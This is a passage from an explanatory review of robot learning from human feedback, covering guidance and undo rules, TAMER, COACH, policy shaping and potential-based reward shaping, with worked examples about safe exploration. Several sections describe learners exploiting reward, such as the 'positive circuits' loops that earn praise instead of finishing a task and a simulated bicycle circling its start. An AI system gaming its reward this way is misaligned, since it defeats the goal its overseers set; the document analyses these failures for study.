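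The study is even weaker evidence about safety, because Suay and Chernova did not count unsafe events. If the robot dropped an object in the wrong place or knocked its arm against the table, the results would show only extra actions. The teacher's rewards had a positive total with guidance and a negative total without it, which suggests that the guided robot made fewer mistakes. But many mistakes in this task, such as using the wrong hand, are harmless.

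Ordinary teachers also found the method much harder to use than Suay did. In a later experiment, 31 people taught the Nao to catch small crawling toy robots on a table, spending ten minutes on each of three teaching methods. With rewards and guidance, even the best-trained robot learned the right action in only about 22% of the possible states. Suay reports that the researchers could teach the task in ten minutes. Many participants saw no improvement until the end, and some stopped giving rewards or changed how they used them. The 31 minutes in the sorting task was therefore a practised teacher's time, and an ordinary household might need far longer.

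### Showing the next action and undoing the last one

A teacher who can't tell what a robot is about to do will often give guidance when the robot doesn't need it. Thomaz and Breazeal therefore had Sophie pause and look at objects before acting. Sophie finds the actions with the highest Q-values and looks for one second at the object each one involves. It looks at several objects in a row when it has no clear favourite, and at only one when it has already settled on an action.

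They tested this in an online version of the game, with an easier task that needed neither the bowl nor the spoon. The website randomly assigned players to a condition. Players whose robot did not use its gaze gave 36% of their guidance when Sophie had three or more equally rated actions to choose from. With gaze, that share was 48%, so more of the guidance came when the robot was undecided.

People may not have been interpreting Sophie's gaze, however. Sophie's pause had a fixed length without gaze, but with gaze it grew longer with each object Sophie looked at. People therefore had the most time to click when the robot was most undecided, which alone could have produced the difference. The explanation may not matter for speeding up learning, because the extra guidance came when it was useful either way.

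It matters more for safety, since a robot can be certain about a dangerous action. The teacher then needs to notice what the robot is looking at, and a longer pause when the robot is undecided does not help. Thomaz and Breazeal do not report whether gaze reduced the number of failures. In their design, the robot also does not wait for approval, and the teacher has few ways to act on a warning. If Sophie is at the oven and looks at the spoon in its hand, the teacher cannot click to forbid the next action, and there may be no other object at the oven to click on.

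The undo rule gives the teacher a way to react in that situation. After any reward below −0.25, Sophie reverses its last action if it can. It can reverse a turn, a pick-up or a put-down, but not the use of one object on another, such as emptying the flour into the bowl.

If the teacher sends −1 as Sophie turns to the oven with the spoon, the reward still lowers the value of the turn, but it now also makes Sophie turn away before it can put the spoon in. The program treats a negative reward as both feedback and guidance, so the teacher does not need to learn a second kind of message.

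Thomaz and Breazeal tested the undo rule online with 97 people, again with random assignment. With the rule, average failures during training fell from 6.94 to 4.37, and average failures before the first success fell from 6.4 to 3.87. Total actions fell by only 12%, which was not statistically significant. Failures per 100 actions fell from about 2.7 to 1.9.

Those results are better evidence of safer exploration than the guidance results are. The experiment was larger and randomised, and the failure rate fell along with the number of failures, so shorter training cannot fully explain the improvement. But the rule suits Sophie's kitchen particularly well, because Sophie usually has to turn to the oven before causing a disaster, and a turn is easy to reverse. If the mug robot has already opened its gripper over the floor, closing it again does not help. Reversing could even cause an accident,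 for example if somebody has stepped behind the robot. The warning also has to arrive in time, since Sophie pauses only briefly before acting again.

### How much choice to leave

The Nao's designers had to decide how many actions each click should allow. Suay explains that guidance has little effect if it leaves a long list of actions, because the robot must still guess. If it leaves only one, the robot doesn't explore, so it learns a policy only as good as the teacher's decisions and won't know what to do in states that the teacher never led it through. Suay and Chernova settled on a short list that always left at least two actions, but they did not compare lists of different lengths.

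Other designs leave the robot more freedom. Thomaz and Breazeal's *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration* describes Leonardo, a humanoid robot that learns partly from curiosity. A person can suggest an action aloud, for example by saying "Leo, try to" and then naming the action and an object. The suggestion makes Leonardo more likely to explore, and when it does, it tries the suggested action first if it can. But it may instead practise something it has learned or study a change it has just noticed. Thomaz's thesis describes separate commands that Leonardo obeys promptly, such as an instruction to press a particular button.

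The amount of choice that helps the robot learn fastest may not be the safest. If the teacher knows a safe action, a command makes the robot take it, while a short list may also include a dangerous one. A suggestion that the robot might ignore does little to prevent an accident. But a command is only as safe as the teacher's judgement. When the teacher knows which object matters but not how to handle it, a robot with some experience may do better choosing the best-rated action from a list, as the Nao usually does.

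### How often to give guidance

A person can't watch a robot all day, so it helps to know how little guidance is enough. Cruz, Magg and colleagues studied this in *Training Agents With Interactive Reinforcement Learning and Contextual Affordances* (2016), using a simulated robot that had to wipe both sides of a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way as it went. The shortest solution took 15 actions. Some mistakes made the task impossible to finish, such as dropping the cup in the wrong place or wiping with the cup instead of the sponge, which might shatter the cup.

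The teacher was another simulated robot that had already learned the task. At each step it gave advice with a fixed probability, and the learner always took the action it named. Cruz and colleagues averaged 100 training runs for each setting. When the advice was always right, giving it on 30% of steps was enough to reduce the number of actions the learner needed, especially in the first attempts. They conclude that any rate above 10% helped somewhat.

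They also simulated a teacher who gets tired, by reducing the probability of advice by 5% after every attempt. The learner began well, then needed more actions per attempt as the advice faded, because it tried poor actions that the teacher had steered it away from earlier. After about 25 attempts it had improved again through its own experience.

This temporary decline points to a risk that is not visible in the average learning speed. A robot that follows good advice has no accidents, but it learns nothing about the actions the teacher helped it to avoid. The Q-values of those actions stay at their starting values, which in this experiment were random numbers between 0 and 1, so an untried action could have a high Q-value. When the teacher leaves, the robot may try the dangerous actions for the first time with nobody there to stop it. Sophie's guided learners visited only half as many states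 as the unguided ones, so they too would have known less about the rest of the kitchen.

In the table-wiping experiment, the learner could not come to harm in this way, because a neural network filtered out every action that would lead to failure. Cruz and colleagues trained the network to predict the result of each action from the robot's current state. Without advice or the filter, the robot took more than 400 attempts to finish the task for the first time, and after 1,000 attempts it succeeded only about 35% of the time. With the filter but no advice, it never failed, and it came close to the shortest solution within 100 attempts.

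The filter alone therefore prevented failures, and the teacher's advice only sped up learning that was already safe. To build the filter, Cruz and colleagues listed the possible failed states themselves and collected examples of the actions that led to them from an earlier run in which the robot had no protection. For a physical robot, somebody would have to supply the same information without breaking the cups.

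### What wrong advice does

People also make mistakes, so Cruz and colleagues varied how often the advice was right. The simulated teacher gave advice on half of all steps, and when it was wrong, it named the worst-rated action instead of the best. When less than 50% of the advice was right, the robot learned more slowly than with no teacher. It still learned the task eventually, because it chose for itself on the half of the steps without advice.

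The 50% figure is very weak evidence of how reliable a teacher must be to keep a robot safe. The wrong advice came from actions that had already passed the filter, so it could only waste time. Without a filter, the teacher would have to be much more reliable. Suppose a teacher advises on half of the steps and is right 98% of the time, but every mistake causes an accident. The chance of an accident is then 1% at each step and about 14% over a 15-step task.

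Occasional mistakes in the advice also keep reducing the robot's reward after it has learned the task. In every test with imperfect advice, even advice that was right 90% of the time, the learner ended up collecting less reward than one with no teacher. A robot that always obeys will follow a bad instruction even when its own Q-values favour a better action. The teacher should therefore give less advice as the robot improves, or the robot should compare the advice with what it already knows.

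The learning algorithm affects how far a teacher's mistake spreads. Cruz and colleagues used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that replaces max Q(s′,a′) in the update with the Q-value of the action the robot takes next. In the earlier example, Q-learning raised the value of the mug robot's drive to the sink from 0.2 to 0.308 because the best action at the sink had a Q-value of 0.8. Suppose a teacher then wrongly advises driving back, which has a Q-value of 0.1. SARSA would lower the value of the drive to the sink to about 0.15, although the drive was correct. Q-learning would still raise it to 0.308, and the robot would lose only the time spent driving back. Bad advice might therefore slow Sophie or the Nao, which use Q-learning, less than it slowed the table-wiping robot.

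Researchers can easily control how many mistakes a simulated teacher makes, but it never becomes annoyed. *Newtonian Action Advice*, a 2018 study of spoken advice, criticises the habit of testing learners with simulated feedback for this reason. The study tested its own method with people as well as in simulation, and found that it could collect more reward and cause less frustration than Policy Shaping, an established way of learning from human teachers. Frustration matters because an irritated teacher may stop helping while the robot still needs advice.

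Speech also introduces a new source of error, because a spoken instruction often leaves out when it applies, whereas a click applies only to the next action. "Put the tray in the oven" is good advice only once the batter is in the tray. A learner that stores the sentence as a general rule could follow it at the wrong moment, even though the teacher was right to say it.

The robot may also mishear. Thomaz and Breazeal asked people to teach Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons by speaking and pointing, and then get it to switch them all on. The robot sometimes misunderstood a word or missed a gesture. For some participants, it looked at whatever they pointed to and shrugged when it was confused. For the others, it looked straight ahead unless it was about to press or point to a button, and gave no sign of confusion.

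The 18 sessions analysed took an average of 105 seconds with the expressive robot and 176 with the other, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. In sessions with at least two errors, the averages were 112 and 293 seconds, which was a significant difference. This second comparison is less secure because it covers only part of an already small group, selected by how their sessions turned out. Still, the videos show how the gaze helped. When people wanted to name the blue button but saw Leonardo still looking at the red one, they quickly pointed to the red button and named that instead. Without this cue, they often discovered a mistake only when they asked the robot to do something. With coloured buttons, a late discovery adds a minute or two, but a robot that has confused the names of two kitchen appliances could do damage before anybody noticed.

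## How a learner should interpret human reward

When a teacher sends the mug robot +1 for driving towards the sink, the teacher may have already included the value of the later delivery in that reward. Or the +1 may be for the drive alone, and the learner must add whatever rewards come afterwards. Q-learning always adds later rewards, so if the teacher has already allowed for the delivery, the learner counts it twice and may even collect more reward by never finishing the job.

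### A loop that pays better than finishing

Suppose the robot is at the sink with the mug in its gripper. Opening the gripper earns 1 and ends the run. Instead, the robot drives back to the middle of the floor, and the teacher sends +0.5 to mean "go back to the sink". Q-learning credits this to the step just taken, the drive away. The robot returns to the sink, earns nothing for doing so, and drives away again. If the teacher always responds in the same way, the robot collects 0.5 on every second step. Ignoring the small step penalty, the loop is worth

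0.5 + 0.75² × 0.5 + 0.75⁴ × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.75²) ≈ 1.14

Putting the mug in the sink is worth only 1, so a robot that maximises discounted reward will keep circling. The step penalty would reduce the value of circling to 0.98, just below the value of finishing, but if the teacher sent 0.52 instead of 0.5, circling would again be worth more than finishing.

The discount factor, gamma, matters more than the exact size of the bonus. Without the step penalty, the loop is worth less than finishing if gamma is below about 0.71, but it is worth about 25 if gamma is 0.99. If gamma is 1, the loop's value has no limit, so it exceeds any finite reward for finishing.

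Praise for past steps can create the same kind of loop, as it did when Ho and colleagues' dog walked through the flowerbeds. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), called this the "positive circuits" problem and traced it to people's habit of giving more praise than punishment. Earlier researchers seem to have avoided the worst of it, without identifying it, by discounting future reward heavily. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone note that programmers rarely set gamma below 0.9 for rewards they write themselves, but it was 0.75 for Sophie and 0.7 for Cobot. One project with a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its full value.

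### TAMER: predicting the teacher's reward

The simplest way to avoid loops is to set gamma to 0, which Najar and Chetouani find in work by Dorigo and Colombetti as early as 1994. TAMER does this too. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive person has already considered an action's long-term effects before rewarding it. The learner then only has to predict what the teacher will think of each action. In its simplest form, with a table of predictions, the update is

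H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + alpha [h − H(s,a)]

Here h is the teacher's reward and H(s,a) is the reward the program predicts for action a in state s. Unlike the Q-learning update, this update has no term for the next state. The program takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If the teacher in the loop example also gives 1 for a delivery, TAMER will come to predict 1 for opening the gripper and 0.5 for driving away, and it will deliver the mug. If the teacher sends nothing, the predictions don't change, because the teacher may have stopped paying attention.

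TAMER normally takes no random actions, which removes the danger of a trained robot opening its gripper at random on one step in forty. If the teacher punishes an action often enough, its predicted reward falls below that of another action, and the robot tries the other action instead. Early praise can keep a robot away from dangers it has never encountered, because an action with a predicted reward above zero ranks ahead of every untried one. But punishment can lead the robot into those dangers. For example, after receiving −1 for driving left, it may try dropping the mug, because the predicted reward for dropping it is still zero.

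People also take time to react, and a fast learner may have started another action before the reward arrives. TAMER therefore divides each reward among recent actions, according to the probability that the teacher was responding to each. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a simulated car rocks between two hills until it can reach the top of one, the learner chose an action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that people responded after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a reward arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

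Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. In their third training run, after two for practice, the program cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best earlier program that also learned step by step cleared about five lines by then and peaked at 50 after 120 games. However, a program that evolved its strategy over 3,000 games reached 586,103 lines. Most of TAMER's trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve it further. With human reward, the program learned quickly but leveled off far below the best score. Learning quickly may matter more for a robot that could hurt someone, but neither Tetris nor Mountain Car can test this because neither involves accidents.

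Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, tried TAMER on Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels. Knox taught it five behaviours, such as approaching an object or turning away from it. The first took 27 minutes of active training and the others between five and ten. Most of the failed sessions went wrong because Knox and the robot had different information. Nexi's movements lagged behind its choices, so when Knox rewarded a turn he saw, the reward could go to a different action. And when the object left the range of the tracking cameras, Nexi kept acting as if the object were still in its last known place. The researchers made each action last longer and added an alarm for lost tracking. They relied on a button that made the robot stand still, rather than on rewards, to prevent collisions.

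### How far ahead to look

Knox and Stone then tested whether a learner could look further ahead without getting caught in loops. They took the reward predictions that TAMER had learned from 19 people in Mountain Car and had another program maximise them with different discount factors (gamma). All 19 resulting drivers ended up failing to reach the goal within 400 steps, the worst possible score, when gamma was 1, and 18 did when it was 0.99. The drivers collected more predicted reward as they got worse at the task, and all five that the researchers watched were repeating a circuit. But the 19 people had trained a learner with gamma at 0, and they might have changed their rewards if they had seen the car circling.

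A second experiment allowed for this by using live teachers. People recruited online trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each person to a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and had 42 people left after removing unusable sessions. The program recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move, so slow learning could not explain a failure.

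Success fell as gamma rose. It was significantly lower with gamma at 1 (p = 0.0006) and at 0.9 (p = 0.03) than at 0. The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant (p = 0.44), but with ten people in one group and eight in the other, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Thirty-five of the 42 people had created at least one loop with a positive total reward. Some teachers adapted, since most of those with gamma at 0.99 or above gave more punishment than praise. But half of all the teachers who gave mainly punishment had still created such a loop.

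Knox and Stone also removed the problem by changing what happens at the goal. They repeated the experiment but sent the robot straight back to the start whenever it reached the water, so that finishing no longer stopped it from earning reward. In the mug example, a new mug would appear on the table and the robot would return there. Deliveries would then come four steps apart, and delivering mugs for ever would be worth 1/(1 − 0.75⁴), or about 1.46, at the moment of each delivery, which is more than the 1.14 from circling. In the maze, teachers did about equally well with every discount factor below 1, and the highest rate of full success came with 0.99.

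Valuing future reward also gave the robots knowledge that TAMER does not provide. Knox and Stone tested the successfully trained robots by blocking the best route just before the goal. Nine of the 19 trained with gamma at 0.99 found another way, but none of those trained with gamma at 0 or 0.7 did. The robots with lower gammas had learned which move to make in each square but not where the moves were supposed to lead. A household robot trained this way may not know how to get around a chair that somebody has moved, so its teacher would have to correct it again.

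The success with a discount factor of 0.99 depended on recalculating the value of every square, which is impossible in a task with millions of states. When Knox and Stone used a program that mostly updated the states near the robot, as Q-learning does, the robot took 272 moves on average to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 when every square was recalculated. Praise had raised the values of the squares the robot had already visited, while distant squares still had a value of zero, so the robot tended to stay where it was. Knox and Stone therefore recommend a low discount factor for practical systems.

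They also added a black pit, closer to the start than the water was, that sent the robot back to the beginning. Far-sighted learning with full recalculation and no final state again did best, though not always by a statistically significant margin. This experiment came closest to testing safe exploration, but they report how often and how quickly the robot reached the water, not how often it fell into the pit.

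### COACH: feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

TAMER predicts the teacher's response to an action and treats that response as fixed, apart from gradual drift. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) suspected that the response depends on how the learner usually behaves. They told people that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at walking to a goal without crossing green tiles. The dog behaved accordingly in the first two rounds. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green tiles but was longer than necessary.

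People responded differently to the same first step depending on how the dog had behaved before it. On a scale from −50 to 50, their average response was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The step was an improvement only for the bad dog. A learner that averaged these responses would conclude that the step was slightly wrong, and would miss that the praise for the bad dog was encouragement.

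MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback approximates the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the current policy would achieve on average from the same state:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the robot nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +0.3. Once the robot has learned to take the best action, the middle one's advantage falls to about −0.3, and a teacher who earlier praised it will now criticise it.

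The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. When an alright dog repeats its usual step, the advantage is zero because the dog is doing no better or worse than its policy, yet people gave that step clearly negative feedback. They may have been annoyed that the dog had not improved. Under the formula, a good dog that took the longer route should have received the most criticism, but its average feedback was slightly, though not significantly, less negative than the alright dog's.

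Their algorithm, COACH, adjusts the policy directly and keeps no Q-values. In its basic form, the update is

Δθ = alpha × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, f is the teacher's feedback, and π(s,a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The gradient, ∇π(s,a), is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Suppose the mug robot has a preference score for each of its four actions, converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax rule, and starts with a 25% chance of each. With alpha at 0.3, feedback of +1 raises the probability of the action it just took to about 31%. If feedback equals the advantage, repeated updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve.

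Surplus praise does less harm here than in Q-learning. If a teacher sent +1 after every action in a state, the updates would cancel out on average, because dividing by π(s,a) gives rare actions a larger update each time they occur. In a short session the updates might not cancel, and the robot could settle into whichever action it happened to take first.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested a faster version of COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the teacher's reaction time, the program applied feedback to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also gave actions before that some credit, which faded over time. For feedback of +1 or −1, the credit fell to about a fifth within a second. For a special reward of +4, it was still about 83% after a minute. The slow fade lets a teacher reward a long sequence of actions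 at once, but it also reinforces any bad actions in the sequence. Because actions also get credit from feedback on later ones, praise can add up again, though only briefly when the credit fades fast.

With COACH, the TurtleBot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or moving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three that did not require combining or extending earlier lessons. The only trainer was a member of the research team who used the teaching strategies that COACH was designed for, so the comparison favoured COACH.

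One demonstration nevertheless exposed a danger in TAMER. The trainer taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many quick rewards that added up to a large number. The trainer also taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. That reward was smaller than the program had predicted for staying still, so the predicted reward for staying still fell below the one for driving. If the ball had been a child, praising the robot for stopping would have made it drive forward. With COACH, any positive feedback for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still.

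### Policy shaping: labels that may be wrong

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), ignore the size of a reward and treat it as a label, "right" or "wrong", from a teacher who sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose each label is correct with probability C, and Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a given state. The probability that the action is right is then

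C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For a teacher who is right 80% of the time and has given two more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability is 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. The result is the same whether the teacher gave two labels or twelve, as long as the difference is two. The probability is 0.5 if the labels balance and 0.2 if there is one more "wrong" label than "right".

The formula treats each action separately. Adding the constraint that exactly one of the mug robot's four actions is right lowers the probability to 0.64/0.76, or about 0.84, if the other three have no labels, because any of those three could be the right one instead.

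The robot still learns from the task's own rewards, and it multiplies the action probabilities from that experience by those from the teacher's labels. Suppose only two actions are possible. The labels favour one by 16 to 1, but the robot's own experience favours the other by 4 to 1. The product favours the teacher's choice by 4 to 1, so the robot takes it 80% of the time. As the robot gains experience, it can overrule a teacher who keeps making mistakes, which the table-wiping robot in Cruz and colleagues' experiment could not do.

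Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher, and compared it with converting the teacher's labels into extra reward. In Frogger, where the player must cross a road and avoid water, the extra reward sometimes led to endless loops, and they had to reduce it to 1, against 500 for getting across. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, policy shaping improved on learning without a teacher in Frogger by 0.45 of the maximum possible reward, compared with 0.11 for the extra reward. When the teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still improved more in Frogger (0.22, compared with 0.05 for the extra reward) but slightly less in Pac-Man (0.13, compared with 0.17).

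A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels in effect turns them into values. It does, but a robot cannot accumulate these values by looping through the same states, because each value affects only the choice of action in the state where the teacher gave the label.

The simulated teacher is a more serious limitation, because its mistakes were random and people's are not. Suppose a teacher labels every right action "right" but, out of kindness, also labels 40% of the wrong ones "right". If right and wrong actions are equally common, this teacher is also correct 80% of the time. But after two "right" labels, the probability that an action is right is only about 0.86, and a single "wrong" label proves that it is wrong, although the formula would still give it a 20% chance of being right. The formula would therefore give too much weight to praise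 and too little to criticism.

### Rewards meant for the next action

All three methods apply a reward to something the robot has already done. When Sophie puts the flour back on the shelf and the teacher rewards the empty bowl, TAMER learns to predict a reward for putting down the flour. Unlike with Q-learning, the error does not spread to earlier actions, but only another human reward can correct it, because TAMER learns only from the teacher. COACH makes putting down the flour more likely, and its version for fast robots does the same for the steps before it.

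Guidance can also cause errors in policy shaping, even though the method allows for mistaken feedback. With C at 0.8, two such messages raise the estimated probability that putting down the flour was right to 94%. A teacher who guides the robot the same way every time produces the same error every time, and the formula treats each repetition as further evidence. The robot's own experience may eventually correct the error, but in a task as long as baking the cake, that could take many attempts.

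For safety, how the methods handle warnings matters more. If the teacher sends −1 as Sophie turns to the oven with the spoon, all three methods have the same weakness as Q-learning. They discourage the turn, but they don't discourage putting the spoon in the oven unless they generalise.

Knox and colleagues changed TAMER in 2012 to deal with this. While Nexi carried out one action, it announced the next one aloud, for example "left". The teacher had two buttons for judging the current action and two more for judging the announced one. The program assigned feedback on the announcement to the planned action and the state in which the robot expected to take it, and learned from that feedback as from any other reward. A robot could therefore learn to avoid a harmful action without ever taking it, which ordinary Q-learning cannot do.

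The announcement lets the teacher object before the robot acts, but the objection may not stop it. The 2013 version of TAMER on Nexi predicted reward by averaging similar past cases, using the square root of the number stored for that action. With 25 stored cases, it would average five. If four of these were +1 and the fifth was the teacher's new −1, the prediction would still be about 0.6, and the robot might go ahead. Knox and colleagues had only a prototype and reported no comparison with ordinary TAMER. A year later, *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* still described learning from feedback given before a harmful action occurs as an expected advantage, not a result.

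### Robot work since then

In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz later adapted these methods to larger problems. They replaced the count of labels with a neural network that estimates whether an action is right, so a label in one state also affects the estimates for similar states. In simulation, their program did as well as or better than the alternatives on average.

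In the 2026 robot papers discussed earlier, people either intervene, as in *UniIntervene++*, or don't need to watch at all, as in Wendl and colleagues' method. Researchers probably turned to interventions partly because a score of −1 marks a robot arm's movement as bad without showing which of the many other possible movements would have been better, whereas a person at the controls can demonstrate a better one. Eggers and colleagues were still studying praise in 2025, but no robot learned from the ratings in their pilot study.

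## Turning advice into reward without changing the task

Policy shaping keeps a teacher's labels out of the reward, but other researchers have tried to use advice as reward without changing the task. *Reward shaping* adds extra reward to the task's own to speed up learning, and it can change which policy is best. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

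### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper that those slides present, found a form of bonus that does not have this effect. The programmer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually higher the closer the state is to success. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives the task's reward plus

F(s,s′) = gamma Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot therefore gains a bonus for reaching a state with a high potential and loses it on leaving. For example, the robot might drive from the middle of the floor (A) to the sink (B) and back, with the mug in its gripper throughout. If gamma is 0.75, Φ(A) is 0 and Φ(B) is 0.5, driving from A to B earns 0.75 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.375, and driving back earns 0.75 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the bonuses for the round trip add up to zero.

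The same thing happens on any route. Each potential along the way enters the discounted total once with a plus sign, when the robot arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. These cancel, and only the potential of the starting state remains:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Here Q′ is the value of an action with the bonuses and Q is its value without them. At the sink, if we ignore the step penalty, the bonuses lower the value of delivering the mug from 1 to 0.5 and the value of circling forever from 0 to −0.5. Both fall by 0.5, so delivering is still better by 1. Klassen points out that the same subtraction applies to every policy, so a policy that is nearly the best with bonuses is also nearly the best without them.

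Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the programmer knows more about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential-based rewards are still the only ones guaranteed to preserve the best policy even when the programmer has certain kinds of knowledge about how the world responds to actions.

### When the guarantee holds

The bonus must use the same gamma as the learner. If the programmer calculates the bonuses with a gamma of 1 while the learner discounts at 0.75, each round trip from A earns 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125, so the robot again gains by circling. If gamma is 1 for both, the task must always end eventually.

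Programmers can more easily overlook final states, where a run ends. The robot never leaves a final state, so the potential it gained by arriving is never subtracted. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With gamma at 0.75, reaching the first brings 107.5 and reaching the second brings 750. Setting the potential of every final state to zero solves the problem. Final states include any state where the programmer cuts a run short after a fixed number of steps.

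This mistake could be dangerous for the mug robot, because breaking the mug ends the run just as delivering it does. Suppose a programmer gives a potential of 10 to every state in which the mug has left the table, including the final ones. From the middle of the floor, dropping the mug is then worth −3.5 and delivering it about −3.67. The best policy is to drop the mug, because the robot then receives the final potential one step sooner. If the final potentials are zero, delivering is better by 1.71, the same margin as without bonuses.

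### What potentials do to exploration

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that a Q-learner with these bonuses behaves exactly like one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value in state s. This holds for epsilon-greedy and most other common action-selection rules. The bonuses therefore act as starting values that later experience overrides.

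But the starting values are the same for all the actions in a state, so they can't guide the robot's first choice there. In the middle of the floor, an untrained mug robot is still as likely to drop the mug as to drive to the sink. If it drives to the sink, the bonus raises the value of that action to about 0.1, and the robot will prefer it next time. If it drives back to the table instead, dropping the mug then ranks above driving back, just as it did without bonuses. Giving the broken-mug state a low potential would not help, because this would change the robot's values only after it had broken a mug. That state is also final, so its potential has to be zero.

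Wiewiora warns that a poorly chosen potential can slow learning badly. If the starting values are too low, the time a learner needs to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are too high, it grows only polynomially, at least when actions have predictable results. High starting values work because an action's estimated value falls once the learner tries it, so the learner moves on to one it has not tried. This is useful in a simulator, but in a kitchen the robot would try every dangerous action at least once.

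### Advice about the next action

In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of state and action, so that a teacher can recommend a particular action. In their *look-ahead advice*, the bonus is

F(s,a,s′,a′) = gamma Φ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

where a′ is the action the robot takes next. The potentials cancel along the route as before, but the remainder now depends on the action:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a)

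A robot that chose by Q′ alone would therefore be biased against the actions the teacher recommended. It must add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q′(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

Suppose the mug robot is holding the mug in the middle of the floor, and all its Q-values are zero. The teacher has set Φ to 0.5 for driving right, −1 for opening the gripper, and 0 for the other two actions. The scores equal the potentials, so the robot drives right before it has received any reward. If its next action, opening the gripper at the sink, has a potential of zero, the bonus for the drive is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The update lowers the drive's Q-value to 0.3 × (−0.04 − 0.5) = −0.162, but its score, 0.338, is still the highest of the four. As the value of the delivery spreads back, the Q-value settles at 0.21 and the score at 0.71, which is the true value of driving to the sink.

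If the bonus uses the best-scoring next action, the scores behave exactly like ordinary Q-values that started at Φ(s,a). Look-ahead advice is then equivalent to starting the table with a low value for opening the gripper, and setting that value directly is simpler when there is a table. Wiewiora suggests that bonuses may still be useful when the states are continuous and a table is impossible.

For safe exploration, this is better than potentials for states, because the warning takes effect before the first accident. The score for opening the gripper stays at −1 until the robot tries it. But the advice changes only the ranking of the actions, so an epsilon-greedy robot can still open its gripper at random.

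A teacher could also give this kind of advice during training. If Sophie's teacher clicked on the empty bowl, the program could raise the potential of picking it up by 0.5, which would immediately raise that action's score by the same amount. Sophie would then usually pick up the bowl, unless it had already learned that another action was much better. In the revised kitchen, by contrast, a click overrides everything Sophie has learned.

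Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan's other method, *look-back advice*, compares the current action with the previous one:

F = Φ(s,a) − Φ(previous state, previous action) / gamma

After the terms cancel, what remains depends only on the previous step. It is the same for every available action, so the robot can choose by its Q-values alone. However, the advice reaches the robot only as a reward for something it has already done. If the previous action had a potential of zero, driving right earns a bonus of 0.5 and dropping the mug brings an extra penalty of 1, but the robot learns of each only by doing it. Look-ahead advice is therefore better for preventing first accidents. It also has firmer theoretical support, because Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan worked out the theory only for look-ahead advice, according to Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions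 as Potential-Based Advice*.

### Converting a teacher's rewards

People with a reward button send rewards, not potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to let a teacher send any reward h and have the program find potentials whose bonuses would match it. The look-ahead bonus equals h if

Φ(s,a) = −h + gamma Φ(s′,a′)

This is the equation for a Q-value, with the negative of the human reward, −h, in place of the task's reward. The program can therefore learn Φ in a second table alongside the Q-values. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if this table starts at zero, the robot has nothing to add back to its Q-values and can choose actions using them alone.

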